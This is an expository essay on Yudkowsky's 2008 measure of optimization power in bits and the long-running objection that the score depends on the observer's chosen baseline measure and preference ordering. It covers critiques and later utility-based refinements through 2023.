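# The baseline-measure objection to Yudkowsky's "Measuring Optimization Power"

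## Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal: optimization counted in bits

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a mind, a machine or a process such as natural selection steers the world towards particular results. It is expressed in bits and based on how likely a result at least as good would have been by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out the measure in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008. Calculating it requires a ranking of the possible results and a prior probability for each. According to the baseline-measure objection, the observer supplies those probabilities, and to some degree the ranking, so the number of bits may depend as much on the observer as on the thing observed. Researchers who want a mathematical account of goal-directed behaviour have kept returning to both the measure and this objection.

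Yudkowsky expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", and he used a car to explain it. In *Optimization*, posted on 13 September, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that a Toyota Corolla contains something like 10^29 atoms. Nearly all the ways of arranging those atoms would not produce a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver worse than the Corolla does. For example, nearly every rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts gives a car without air conditioning. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target to get a working car at all. Yudkowsky proposes to measure how small that target is.

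### From target size to bits

The calculation starts from a set of outcomes, the possible end states of the world or of the part of it under study. It also needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. The ranking may contain ties but not cycles. In evolutionary biology, allele A can beat allele B, which beats C, which beats A, and Yudkowsky does not count such cycles as optimization. Finally, the calculation needs a measure that gives each outcome a weight, which later sections call the baseline measure (Yudkowsky writes "a measure"). If the list of outcomes is finite, one can weight them all equally, which amounts to counting them. If the outcomes are continuous, they can't be counted, so one has to choose a measure to integrate over.

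Now take the outcome x that the process actually achieved. Add up the weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, including x itself, and divide by the total weight. The result is the probability that a random draw from the baseline would do at least as well. Optimization power, OP for short, is minus the base-two logarithm of that probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

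In *Measuring Optimization Power*, his fuller account of 27 October 2008, Yudkowsky explains that he uses a logarithm because the improbabilities are so large. Someone who randomly reordered a book's letters would need far more than a trillion tries to match a play by Shakespeare, and logarithms make such numbers manageable. A process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million.

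Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates the scale with eight equally likely outcomes, ranked without ties. The best outcome scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits because only one outcome in eight is at least as good. The second best scores 2 bits because two in eight are at least as good. The fourth best scores 1 bit, the fifth best scores log₂(8/5), or about 0.68, and the worst scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good. Each additional bit halves the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. A random draw from the eight scores about 1.09 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits means very little by itself.

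Bits from independent problems add up. Suppose a process faces two separate puzzles of this kind and reaches the second-best outcome in each. The chance of doing at least that well is 1/4 on each puzzle and 1/16 on both, so the joint score is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the sum of 2 bits from each puzzle. The bits add because probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This assumes that "at least as good" means "at least as good on both puzzles". If the ordering instead ranks pairs by the sum of their two places, a best and a third best tie with two second bests. Six of the 64 pairs then qualify instead of four, and the joint score drops to about 3.4 bits.

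*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), published two days after the October post, explains why Yudkowsky measured optimization by the rarity of outcomes rather than by their utility. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to show how much better one is than another, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary, since adding 3 to every utility or multiplying every one by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged. Average utility can therefore be used to compare one system with itself on different occasions, but not to compare two systems that have different goals. Rarity can be used for both because "one in a million" means the same for a chess player as for a car designer, provided that both figures come from comparable baselines. The baseline is therefore essential to the proposal, because it supplies the common scale that utilities lack.

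Yudkowsky does need utilities to measure plans rather than outcomes. A plan usually has several possible outcomes, and a ranking of outcomes alone cannot settle whether a fair chance of something excellent is better than a certainty of something decent. That comparison requires the plan's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. One can then ask what share of all possible plans would do as well or better. The result also depends on the evaluator's knowledge. If the planner has better probabilities than the evaluator, the evaluator will underrate the plan, and the sign of this is that the planner keeps getting higher average utility than the evaluator expected.

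### Surprise and entropy

Yudkowsky interprets OP in Bayesian terms as how surprised you would be by an outcome this good if you assumed that no optimizer was present. Altair points out that minus the logarithm of an event's probability is called its surprisal in information theory, and that OP is the surprisal of the event "the outcome ranks at least this high".

Highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of optimization. Suppose you learn only that an outcome ranks in the top 1/1024, which is 10 bits. If an optimizer would have been certain to do that well, such a result is 1,024 times as likely with an optimizer as by chance. If an optimizer would have done that well only half the time, the ratio is 512.

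A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar fault of p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. A Bayesian needs the probability of the exact outcome under each hypothesis. If we knew beforehand that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right. OP covers only the chance half of a Bayesian comparison, and we still have to say what an optimizer would have been likely to do.

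Yudkowsky also compares the quantity with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. You do not know whether it is at 1 or 0, and you force it to 1. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total physical entropy cannot fall, so the bit of entropy removed from the switch must go elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. But the preference ordering ranks outcomes only by the switch's position, so outcomes that differ only in the photon tie. Half the baseline weight lies on outcomes with the switch at 1, so forcing it there scores one bit. Yudkowsky describes this as a fall in entropy relative to a preference ordering. Unlike thermodynamic entropy, this kind can fall for the universe as a whole.

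The example works because people care about a few things and are indifferent to the rest. If every photon mattered as much as the switch, each bit of order gained in one place would mean losing an equally important bit elsewhere, and optimization would be impossible. "Entropy" is used loosely here, since entropy is an average of surprisals over a whole distribution and OP is measured for a single outcome, but the point about where the disorder goes still holds.

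### Working out what a process is aiming at

This measure assumes that we already know the preference ordering. Any particular string of heads and tails from 30 coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. If we used an ordering that ranked the string we got above all others, we would credit some hidden mind with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky raises this case himself, and the economist Robin Hanson made the more general point, in a comment on *Optimization*, that we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference unless we start with a fairly narrow idea of which preferences are likely.

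Yudkowsky's remedy is the Minimum Message Length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. Under this principle, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest message containing both the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained. Saying that a mind wanted the coin string requires spelling out the string, which takes as many bits as reporting the flips directly, so positing the mind doesn't shorten the message. In the October discussion with economists, he made the same point by saying that the hypothesis that the lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular date has almost no prior probability.

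"It plays to win" is a short description of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and it helps predict the result of game after game, even for someone who could not predict a single move. Some of the evidence is needed to establish that there is an optimizer, some to identify its goal and some to estimate its power. These assumptions should then improve predictions of the remaining evidence by more than enough to justify adding them.

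Yudkowsky adds the condition that there must be no better description that leaves out goals. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, since "it always lands heads" is shorter. Describing a process as optimization is useful when we cannot follow the intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. He acknowledges that this depends on the predictor's knowledge. A powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the parts of a machine and never mention what the human wanted.

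Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that most things worth calling optimizers keep their preferences for longer than the interval between our observations of them, and that things of one kind, such as people, tend to have similar preferences. This is a good answer when observations repeat, but it is weaker for a single event. Yudkowsky conceded in a later comment that with only one problem to go on, a description of the goal may be hardly shorter than a description of the output. Sometimes a partial ordering of preferences is enough. An explorer who found alien cables made of flexible high-temperature superconductor could recognise a superb solution to the problem of carrying current, and infer a designer, without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

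### Power, intelligence and impressiveness

OP measures what a process achieves, regardless of its means. One reader objected that, on this view, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world to his wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent. The October post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes a program that scores many bits at chess and none at anything else, and "efficient" takes into account the resources used. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which engineers cannot, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so Yudkowsky rates it as stupid by human standards.

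It is less clear how to account for the resources used. In September Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources. Hanson replied that this makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely conceded the point, calling the division "handwaving" and saying he might have to settle for a partial ranking of minds. In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because bits are a logarithmic measure. A blind searcher that doubles its number of tries gains only about one bit, so it would have to multiply its effort by roughly a trillion to go from 40 bits to 80.

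Impressiveness also differs from optimization power. A solution that a person finds without effort does not seem improbable to them, though a chimpanzee might never find it. People therefore give no credit for "obvious" solutions, which Yudkowsky thought was one reason many said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. They also count the work of writing a program only once, however many problems it solves. Deep Blue's programmers built the machine once, but it had to search afresh in every game. He concluded that human impressiveness is a complicated notion, best built on top of optimization power rather than used as a starting point.

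In terms of the formula, though, much of the difference between power and impressiveness is a difference in baseline. Someone who discounts obvious solutions measures how improbable the result was for a reasonably clever person, whereas Yudkowsky measures how improbable it was for a random generator. His reason is that no problem is easy in an absolute sense unless simple random selection is the base case.

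The 2008 posts use two different baselines. One is a plain count of possible arrangements. The other, in the passage on Bayesian surprise, is a prior measure that describes "the unoptimized probabilities", which suggests the probabilities with no optimizer present. The two may agree for a row of coins, but they differ for the Corolla. Without car makers, its atoms would be lying in ore and crude oil, rather than being equally likely to be in any arrangement that geometry permits.

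Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to compute exact values of OP for real problems. He offered it as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate, much like Bayesian updating. The September post already defines power as improbability "relative to a measure and a preference ordering", so he did not present it as a property of the process alone. Critics began to challenge the choice of measure almost immediately, and the argument since then has mainly been about whether a number that changes with the baseline can still distinguish a strong optimizer from a weak one.

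## The first objections, 2008 to 2012: who chooses the measure and the ordering

An observer who chooses the baseline can give an achieved outcome x any positive OP score, provided some possible outcome is worse than x. OP depends only on how much baseline weight falls on the outcomes at least as good as x. To get a score of k bits, the observer puts a weight of 2^−k on those outcomes and the rest on the worse ones. If no possible outcome is worse than x, then x scores 0 on every baseline.

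In the earlier example of eight ranked outcomes, the second best scores 2 bits when all eight have equal weight. With the same ranking, it scores 10 bits if the top two outcomes have a combined weight of 1/1024, and about 0.09 bits if their combined weight is 15/16.

An observer who can choose the ordering can similarly raise the score of any outcome by ranking it alone at the top, but only up to minus the logarithm of its baseline weight. With eight equally weighted outcomes, whichever one occurred scores 3 bits if ranked first and 0 if ranked last.

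If everyone accepts the same ordering, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever the baseline. Suppose y ranks above x. Every outcome at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, so the group for y lies inside the group for x and cannot have more total weight. The baseline still affects how far apart the scores are. The best and second-best of the eight outcomes score 3 and 2 bits with equal weights, but 10 and 2 bits if the best has a weight of 1/1024 and the two together have a weight of 1/4.

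This guarantee does not extend to processes with different orderings. Suppose one process reaches x and another reaches y, and each one's group of equally good or better outcomes contains something that the other's lacks. An observer can then make either process rank as the stronger by shifting baseline weight from outcomes found only in its group to outcomes found only in the other's. Yudkowsky had preferred rarity to utility because he wanted to compare minds with different goals, and the choice of baseline matters most for that comparison.

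### Choosing the ordering

Hanson's comment was about the ordering. He said that a loose enough prior over preferences can explain any behaviour, but that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that he required posited preferences to help predict outcomes, which an ordering invented afterwards to fit the result cannot do.

Later readers found harder cases. In 2012, a commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a short post from May of that year by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggested scoring a process against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. The commenter immediately saw that, by this measure, everyone would turn out to want the laws of physics to hold and would succeed perfectly. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. The principle identifies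 the path a physical system takes by a quantity called the action, which is usually as small as possible along that path. The commenter could never think of a better path than the one the planets take.

The principle of least action predicts planetary orbits very well, so requiring good predictions isn't enough to exclude these cases. Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that leaves out goals. This excludes them, because Newton's equations give the same orbits without any reference to goals.

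Another commenter returned to the example of the switch that saves the world and gives off a photon of waste heat when flicked. After a single flick, a second observer could perhaps describe the agent as a photon maximiser that hit the switch by accident, rather than as an agent trying to save the world. But if we change the wiring so that leaving the switch alone gives off more heat, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and we can test which is right.

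Yudkowsky has a fairly good answer about the ordering, at least for a process we can observe more than once, but it doesn't settle the baseline measure. Two observers may agree on a process's preference ordering and expect the same behaviour from it, yet give different weights to the outcomes it avoided and so report different numbers of bits.

### Legg's objection: small targets that are easy to hit

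Shane Legg began the main exchange about the measure in September 2008. He was then working on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He objected that the relative size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to hit. In a huge, smooth space that slopes towards the optimum, a simple program can reach it by following the slope. A bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure, or if its slopes lead away from the target.

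Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of looking for the point closest to the origin. Suppose each point has 100 coordinates, and each coordinate can take 1,024 values. That makes 2^1000 points, only one of which is best, so a program that sets every coordinate to zero scores 1,000 bits. With 200 coordinates, the same method scores 2,000 bits.

A commenter named Toby compared two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all neighbouring bits must match. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

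Yudkowsky answered Legg with an early version of his distinction between impressiveness and power. He distinguished how hard a problem feels from how much power a process exerts in solving it. People don't find it hard to keep their hearts beating, for example, though part of the brainstem works at it constantly.

He also compared a measure to the order in which a search proceeds. People who have lost their keys look first where the keys are most likely to be or where it is easiest to check. That order resembles a measure that puts most of its weight on those places, and the solutions we call "obvious" have a large weight in our own measure. He wrote that one could use such a measure instead of the equal-weight one, "but at that point you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem."

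He used the same reasoning in his reply to Toby. The matching-bits task seems easy because a human sees at once that a short program will solve it. If the solver had to submit random strings to a black box that returned only yes or no, the matching-bits task would be harder than the song. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* objected that this changes the problem. If the box gave partial credit and the solver could learn from it, the matching-bits task would again be much easier than the song.

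Legg replied that little of this was new to him and that the number of bits still did not reflect the structure of the space. He thought that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny the point. Those theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so someone who thought real problems resembled that average could ignore structure. When Yudkowsky repeated his distinction, Legg reminded him that he had offered the bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". On problems like Goetz's, a very simple algorithm on modest hardware would get a massive score, but Legg saw no reasonable sense in which it was a powerful mind.

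Legg was right about this, and the definition of intelligence that Yudkowsky published the next month partly accommodates it. Goetz's program has a high OP but can do only one thing, so it isn't a cross-domain optimizer. OP by itself is still a poor guide to ability, though. In 2012 a commenter illustrated this with two problems that a random guess is equally likely to solve. One is subtraction, finding a number y such that x + y = z. The other is finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true or false as required, which is a famously hard kind of problem in computer science. Programs that solve them would score the same number of bits.

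The obvious fix is to give more weight to solutions that are easy to find. If the baseline favoured the points a slope-following program reaches first, Goetz's program would score almost nothing. But the score would then measure how much better a process does than a slope-following program, and someone would have to decide that such a program is the right standard.

The commenter Andy suggested re-expressing the hard space in terms of an easy one so that target sizes would be comparable. Legg replied with the extreme case of listing all the points from best to worst, where the optimum is the first point on the list but whoever wrote the list has already solved the problem. Another commenter, anon15, asked whether such a conversion wasn't the same as choosing a different measure on the original space.

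When outcomes vary continuously, the score under an equal-weight measure depends on which quantity is weighted equally. For example, suppose a workshop can make a cube with sides of any length up to one metre, prefers smaller cubes, and delivers one with sides of half a metre. If equal ranges of side length have equal weight, half of the possible cubes are at least as good, and the workshop scores 1 bit. If equal ranges of volume have equal weight, only one eighth are at least as good, and it scores 3 bits. Both baselines are "equal-weight", and neither assumes anything about how hard it is to make a cube.

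A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky whether he had thought about how to choose a measure, given that real solutions are not discrete and can't simply be counted. Yudkowsky did not answer him directly there. The post takes "simple random selection" as the base case, which doesn't settle whether to select by length or by volume.

Another suggestion was to average over many problems. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as David compared a program that can climb a single hill with one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range. The second seems more powerful, but if the two spaces are the same size, both programs get the same score. Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to integrate over a measure, not to describe the space as any particular kind of searcher would see it. David later proposed scoring each program by its average over a class of landscapes.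 This gives the two programs different scores, and it would expose Goetz's program too, but someone still has to choose the class and decide how much each landscape counts. One commenter proposed a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can generate. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the commenter specified a "simple" reference machine.

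### Tyler's objection and the printer

Tim Tyler, also commenting on the September post, complained that the measure leaves out time, resources and the number of solutions tried. If you ignore them, he wrote, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything. He thought the score depended mostly on the size of the problem space and suggested "factor" as a better name than "power".

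The argument about exhaustive search resumed in May 2012, after Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what "a million random tries" meant. One participant argued that the outcome already reflects limits on resources, so a machine scores zero if it spends a year on an exhaustive search and someone smashes it before it produces anything. Another objected that exhaustive search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The first replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. That is a reasonable answer about resources, but it doesn't address the size of the space.

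In a second post the following month, Armstrong adapted an example of Tyler's to show why. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10^10 possible outputs and only one is at least as good as 0, so the agent scores log₂ 10^10, or about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66. The agent prints 0 in both cases and the task is no harder, but each extra digit the printer can handle adds about 3.3 bits.

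Tyler originally asked for the smallest prime above a million. The answer scores about 30 bits if the allowed range ends at a billion, and about 40 if it ends at a trillion. A commenter had made the same point in 2008 about compressing the human genome. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably makes that task no harder, but if every program has equal weight, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

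The score can also be absurdly low. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its efforts to check that the coin is gone. The AI still cannot score more than one bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

The agent with the bigger printer does avoid more alternatives, which one could offer as a defence of equal weights, but those alternatives were never likely. Suppose the baseline gives 0 a weight of 1/2, 1 a weight of 1/4, 2 a weight of 1/8, and so on. Printing 0 then scores almost exactly 1 bit on either printer, because the bigger printer's extra numbers have almost no weight. But to justify this baseline, we would need some idea of what the printer would produce if the agent did not control it.

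### Worlds with and without the system

*Measuring Optimization Power* treats a high score as evidence of an optimizer, and this inference needs a baseline of that kind. The commenter who compared OP to a p-value also suggested that the inference would work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits.

Suppose that an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits, and that outcomes are continuous. A 10-bit result is then about 15 times as likely with an optimizer as without one, which is much weaker evidence than the figure of one in 1,024 suggests. Each further bit doubles the ratio, as Yudkowsky would want, but any score below about 6 bits is evidence against an optimizer.

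These figures also assume that the baseline gives the real probabilities without an optimizer, but equal weights often don't match those probabilities. Suppose we rank arrangements of sodium and chlorine atoms by how regular they are. If every arrangement had equal weight, a grain of salt would have an enormous OP. But salt crystals form whenever seawater dries, so the high score shows only that the arrangements were not equally likely.

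Armstrong, who also doubted that OP could handle uncertain outcomes, asked in June 2012 what it means to describe the world without the optimizer. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system S brings about the second best. "Equally likely" has to mean equally likely if S did not exist. But each outcome is an end state of the whole world, which includes whether S exists. So there are eight worlds without S, all equally likely, and eight with S, of which only the second best is possible, because S brings it about.

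The calculation ranks the achieved outcome, which comes from the worlds with S, among the worlds without S. This requires deciding which of the worlds without S is the same as the achieved one "apart from S". Armstrong found it hard to say what that phrase could mean. S may have changed almost everything, and the worst world with S in it is one that S would never have allowed. He concluded that the measure needs some form of coarse-graining, a rule that treats worlds as the same outcome when they differ only in certain respects.

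Such a rule is easy to find for the switch that saves the world, since only the switch's position matters. For larger systems, it may not even be clear what to remove. In 2008, a commenter imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy available to get out, and asked whether the energy counts as part of the optimization process. If so, removing the process also removes the energy. Otherwise, the energy stays, and something else might use it.

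The preference ordering can supply the rule if S doesn't care whether it exists. OP requires only the baseline weight of the worlds at least as good as the achieved one, and an ordering that ranks both worlds with S and worlds without it can provide that weight without matching them in pairs. But if S prefers any world that contains it to any world that doesn't, no world without S is as good as the achieved one. The probability is then zero, and S scores infinitely many bits just by existing.

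One of Armstrong's readers proposed starting with the possible outputs of S instead of the end states of the world, and ranking the outputs by what they lead to. Since S exists whichever output it chooses, this removes the need to match two kinds of world. But the number-printing agent's possible outputs are all the numbers its printer can print, so it would still score 33 bits with one printer and 66 with the other.

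## The refinements of 2012 to 2023: a default distribution and utilities

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline and the ordering, the 2008 formula scores only definite outcomes. Most actions have several possible outcomes. In June 2012, in the same post as the printer example, Armstrong argued that OP has no sensible rule for combining them.

He took eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, with utilities from 0 to 7. X4 scores 1 bit, X6 scores 2 and X7 scores 3. Suppose a system has an even chance of ending in X4 or X7. The usual rule for entropy is to average the two parts and add one bit for not knowing which is the case. That would give the gamble 3 bits, the same as ending in X7 for certain, which can't be right when half the time the system ends in X4, a worse outcome.

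A plain average gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as X6. Armstrong objected that the utilities can change greatly without changing the ranking, and therefore without changing any OP score. Raising X7's utility from 7 to ten trillion makes the gamble far better than X6. Then raising X6's utility to ten trillion minus one makes X6 far better than the gamble, but both still score 2 bits.

He also tried treating every possible gamble over the eight outcomes as an outcome itself, weighting them all equally. Getting X7 with certainty then scores infinitely many bits, because it is a single point in a continuous space and nothing else there is as good. Averaging makes this worse, because a gamble with a 10^−1000 chance of X7, and X0 otherwise, would also score infinitely many bits, although nearly every alternative is better.

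A commenter replied that nobody is ever certain of an outcome, so the infinity is harmless, and that the averaging should be dropped. One could instead ask what share of all gambles has an expected utility at least as high as the one being scored. This is consistent and close to what Yudkowsky had suggested for plans, but it needs utilities and a baseline over gambles, so the observer has to say how probable the various probabilities were. For example, with two outcomes and equal weight on every chance of the better one from 0 to 1, a 50% chance scores 1 bit and a 90% chance about 3.3 bits.

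### Altair and the rate of change of expected utility

In November 2012 Altair considered the problem in terms of utilities. He compared two optimizers that reach outcomes of equal utility and have the same baseline probability of doing at least that well, so their OP is the same. Yet the second seems less impressive than the first if the outcomes it missed were vastly better, and more impressive if the outcomes it avoided were vastly worse.

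Altair wanted a measure of how much optimization is going on at each moment. It should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. A constant positive OP should also make expected utility grow exponentially, since he expected optimizers to get better at improving themselves. The plain rate of change fails the second test, because a constant rate gives only steady growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but the sign comes out wrong when expected utility is negative. He tentatively settled on dividing by its absolute value:

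OP = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

This formula's result depends on where the utility scale places zero. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 2 an hour, OP is 0.2 an hour. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preference, but it lowers OP to 0.02 an hour. Subtracting 10 instead makes the formula divide by zero.

Altair knew this but wondered whether utility has a natural zero after all, since we wouldn't say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. A commenter replied that the utility of stubbing a toe means the change from not having stubbed it. The commenter's answer is stronger, because the apparent zero is a comparison with some other state of affairs, which somebody has to choose.

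Two other commenters on Altair's post arrived at a formula whose result stays the same when the zero and unit of the utility scale change. It takes the expected utility of what the system actually does, subtracts the average expected utility of everything it could have output, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of those alternatives. Altair objected to using random output as the baseline, because a car whose controls move at random jerks about and hits things, while a car with no capability stays still. In October 2014 a forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

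### Averaging over a default distribution

The next sustained attempt took information theory as its model. Claude Shannon had turned a vague notion of information into a quantity that means the same thing in every setting, and mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, asked whether optimization allows something similar. The post assumes a default distribution p, which gives the probability of each outcome if we do nothing or take some default action. Each available action a has its own distribution over outcomes. A definite outcome scores as before, with p as the baseline, and an action scores the average over its possible outcomes:

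OP(a) = Σ P(x if we take a) × OP(x)

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a good reason for averaging over a machine's real probabilities instead of its observed results. Imagine a machine that nearly always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state, worth 3 bits, and otherwise in the second best, worth 2. By bad luck, it reaches the second best in two of three tries. Its results average 7/3 bits, which understates its optimization power, since the average over its real probabilities is almost 3.

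But this is the averaging rule that Armstrong had rejected, and under it changing the baseline can reverse a comparison even between actions with the same goal. Suppose the default probabilities of a bad, a middling and a good outcome are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. A sure middling outcome scores 1 bit, because the default does at least that well half the time. An even gamble between bad and good scores the average of 0 and 3 bits, which is 1.5, so it counts as the stronger action. If the default probabilities are instead 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sure outcome scores 2 bits and the gamble still scores 1.5.

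When outcomes are definite and the ordering is shared, the better outcome never scores lower, whatever the baseline. This is not guaranteed for gambles. Neither verdict depends on how much better the good outcome is than the middling one, which anyone choosing between the two actions would want to know.

### Weighting by utility

To bring that information in, mattmacdermott replaced shares of probability with shares of expected utility. Measure each outcome's utility from the worst outcome, w, and ask what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

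OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ over y at least as good as x of p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ over all y of p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) ]

Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't change the score. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits, whatever its utility, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum and the best two therefore make up the whole total. So the second best outcome doesn't score more, as was hoped, when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

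It also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 10, the best scores log₂(11/10), or about 0.14 bits. Adding an outcome with utility minus one million and probability zero puts the other three about a million units above the worst outcome, so the differences between their utilities hardly matter. The best then scores about 1.58 bits and the middle one about 0.58, as they would under the original OP.

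Both 2023 posts say that an impossible outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but their formula instead approaches Yudkowsky's measure as the worst utility falls. The posts are still right that the formula is brittle, because such an outcome can erase the information that the utilities were meant to add.

One reader suggested measuring utility from the default instead of from the worst outcome. The average difference from the default's expected utility is zero by definition, so the formula would divide by zero.

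### Wentworth's bits

The May post also examined a way of getting bits from utilities without a default distribution, which John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), proposed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely things and long ones for unlikely things. Morse code, for example, has one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a model gives x a probability q(x), the best code for that model uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe x. Wentworth's model describes the world as the optimizer would like it to be. If the model gives a finished house a high probability and a pile of lumber a low one, the house has the shorter description, so building it shortens the description of the world.

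For a finite set of outcomes, any utility function yields such a model. Give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the shortest average description also has the highest expected utility.

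With utilities 0, 1 and 3, for example, Z is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11, and the descriptions take about 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 3 bits, the difference in utility. Multiplying all the utilities by ten raises the saving to 30 bits without changing any preference. Wentworth pointed out this free scale factor himself, but told a commenter that compression still gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small.

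The exchange began with the example of someone who likes three quarters of the 2^100 possible states and dislikes the rest. Yudkowsky's count assigns a liked state about 0.42 bits. Under Wentworth's formula, moving from a disliked state to a liked one saves 1 bit if the utilities are 0 and 1, and 5 bits if they are 0 and 5. The count gives a fixed size to an all-or-nothing target, but mattmacdermott showed that for ordinary utilities the extra bits are just extra units of expected utility.

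### Six conditions and what they imply

In August 2023 mattmacdermott and a co-author, Alexander, tried working backwards from the properties that a measure ought to have. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, treats OP as a function of the default distribution, the action's distribution and the utility function, and lists six conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in any of the three make only small changes in OP.
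2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves OP unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to every utility leaves OP unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores 0 if its expected utility equals the default's.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: if we choose between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

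A seventh, informal condition asks for something "interesting and not weird", which above all means that OP shouldn't simply repeat expected utility. (Continuity has to exempt an agent that is indifferent to everything. Otherwise one could shrink any utility function towards zero without changing the score, and condition 4 would force every score to be 0.)

Averaged OP fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the other two has an expected utility of 2 but scores about 0.79 bits. Continuity fails at ties, because when an outcome just below x rises to equal it, that outcome's whole probability is added at once to the probability of outcomes at least as good as x.

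The main result is that the first six conditions rule out the seventh, or very nearly. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is an average of scores for its outcomes. By strict monotonicity, those outcome scores must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two such functions can differ only in their zero and unit, so the outcome scores are the utilities again, rescaled. Condition 4 then puts the zero at the default, which leaves:

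OP(a) = (expected utility of a − expected utility of the default) / s

The unit s is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. For instance, it might be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* allows that a subtler choice of s could still prove interesting, but calls the result moderately strong evidence against this. One reader of the May post had proposed counting standard deviations of improvement over the default, much like the 2012 suggestion. This makes the standard deviation the unit s. The reader also advised dropping bits altogether if utilities were to matter.

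The formula does remove the reversal between the sure outcome and the gamble. Changing the default moves the zero and perhaps the unit, but the action with the higher expected utility always scores higher. The formula doesn't solve the problem of comparing agents with different goals, because each agent has its own s. In a comment on the May post, another reader argued that utility-based measures should compare only agents with the same utility function. That would rule out the comparison Yudkowsky had introduced bits to make.

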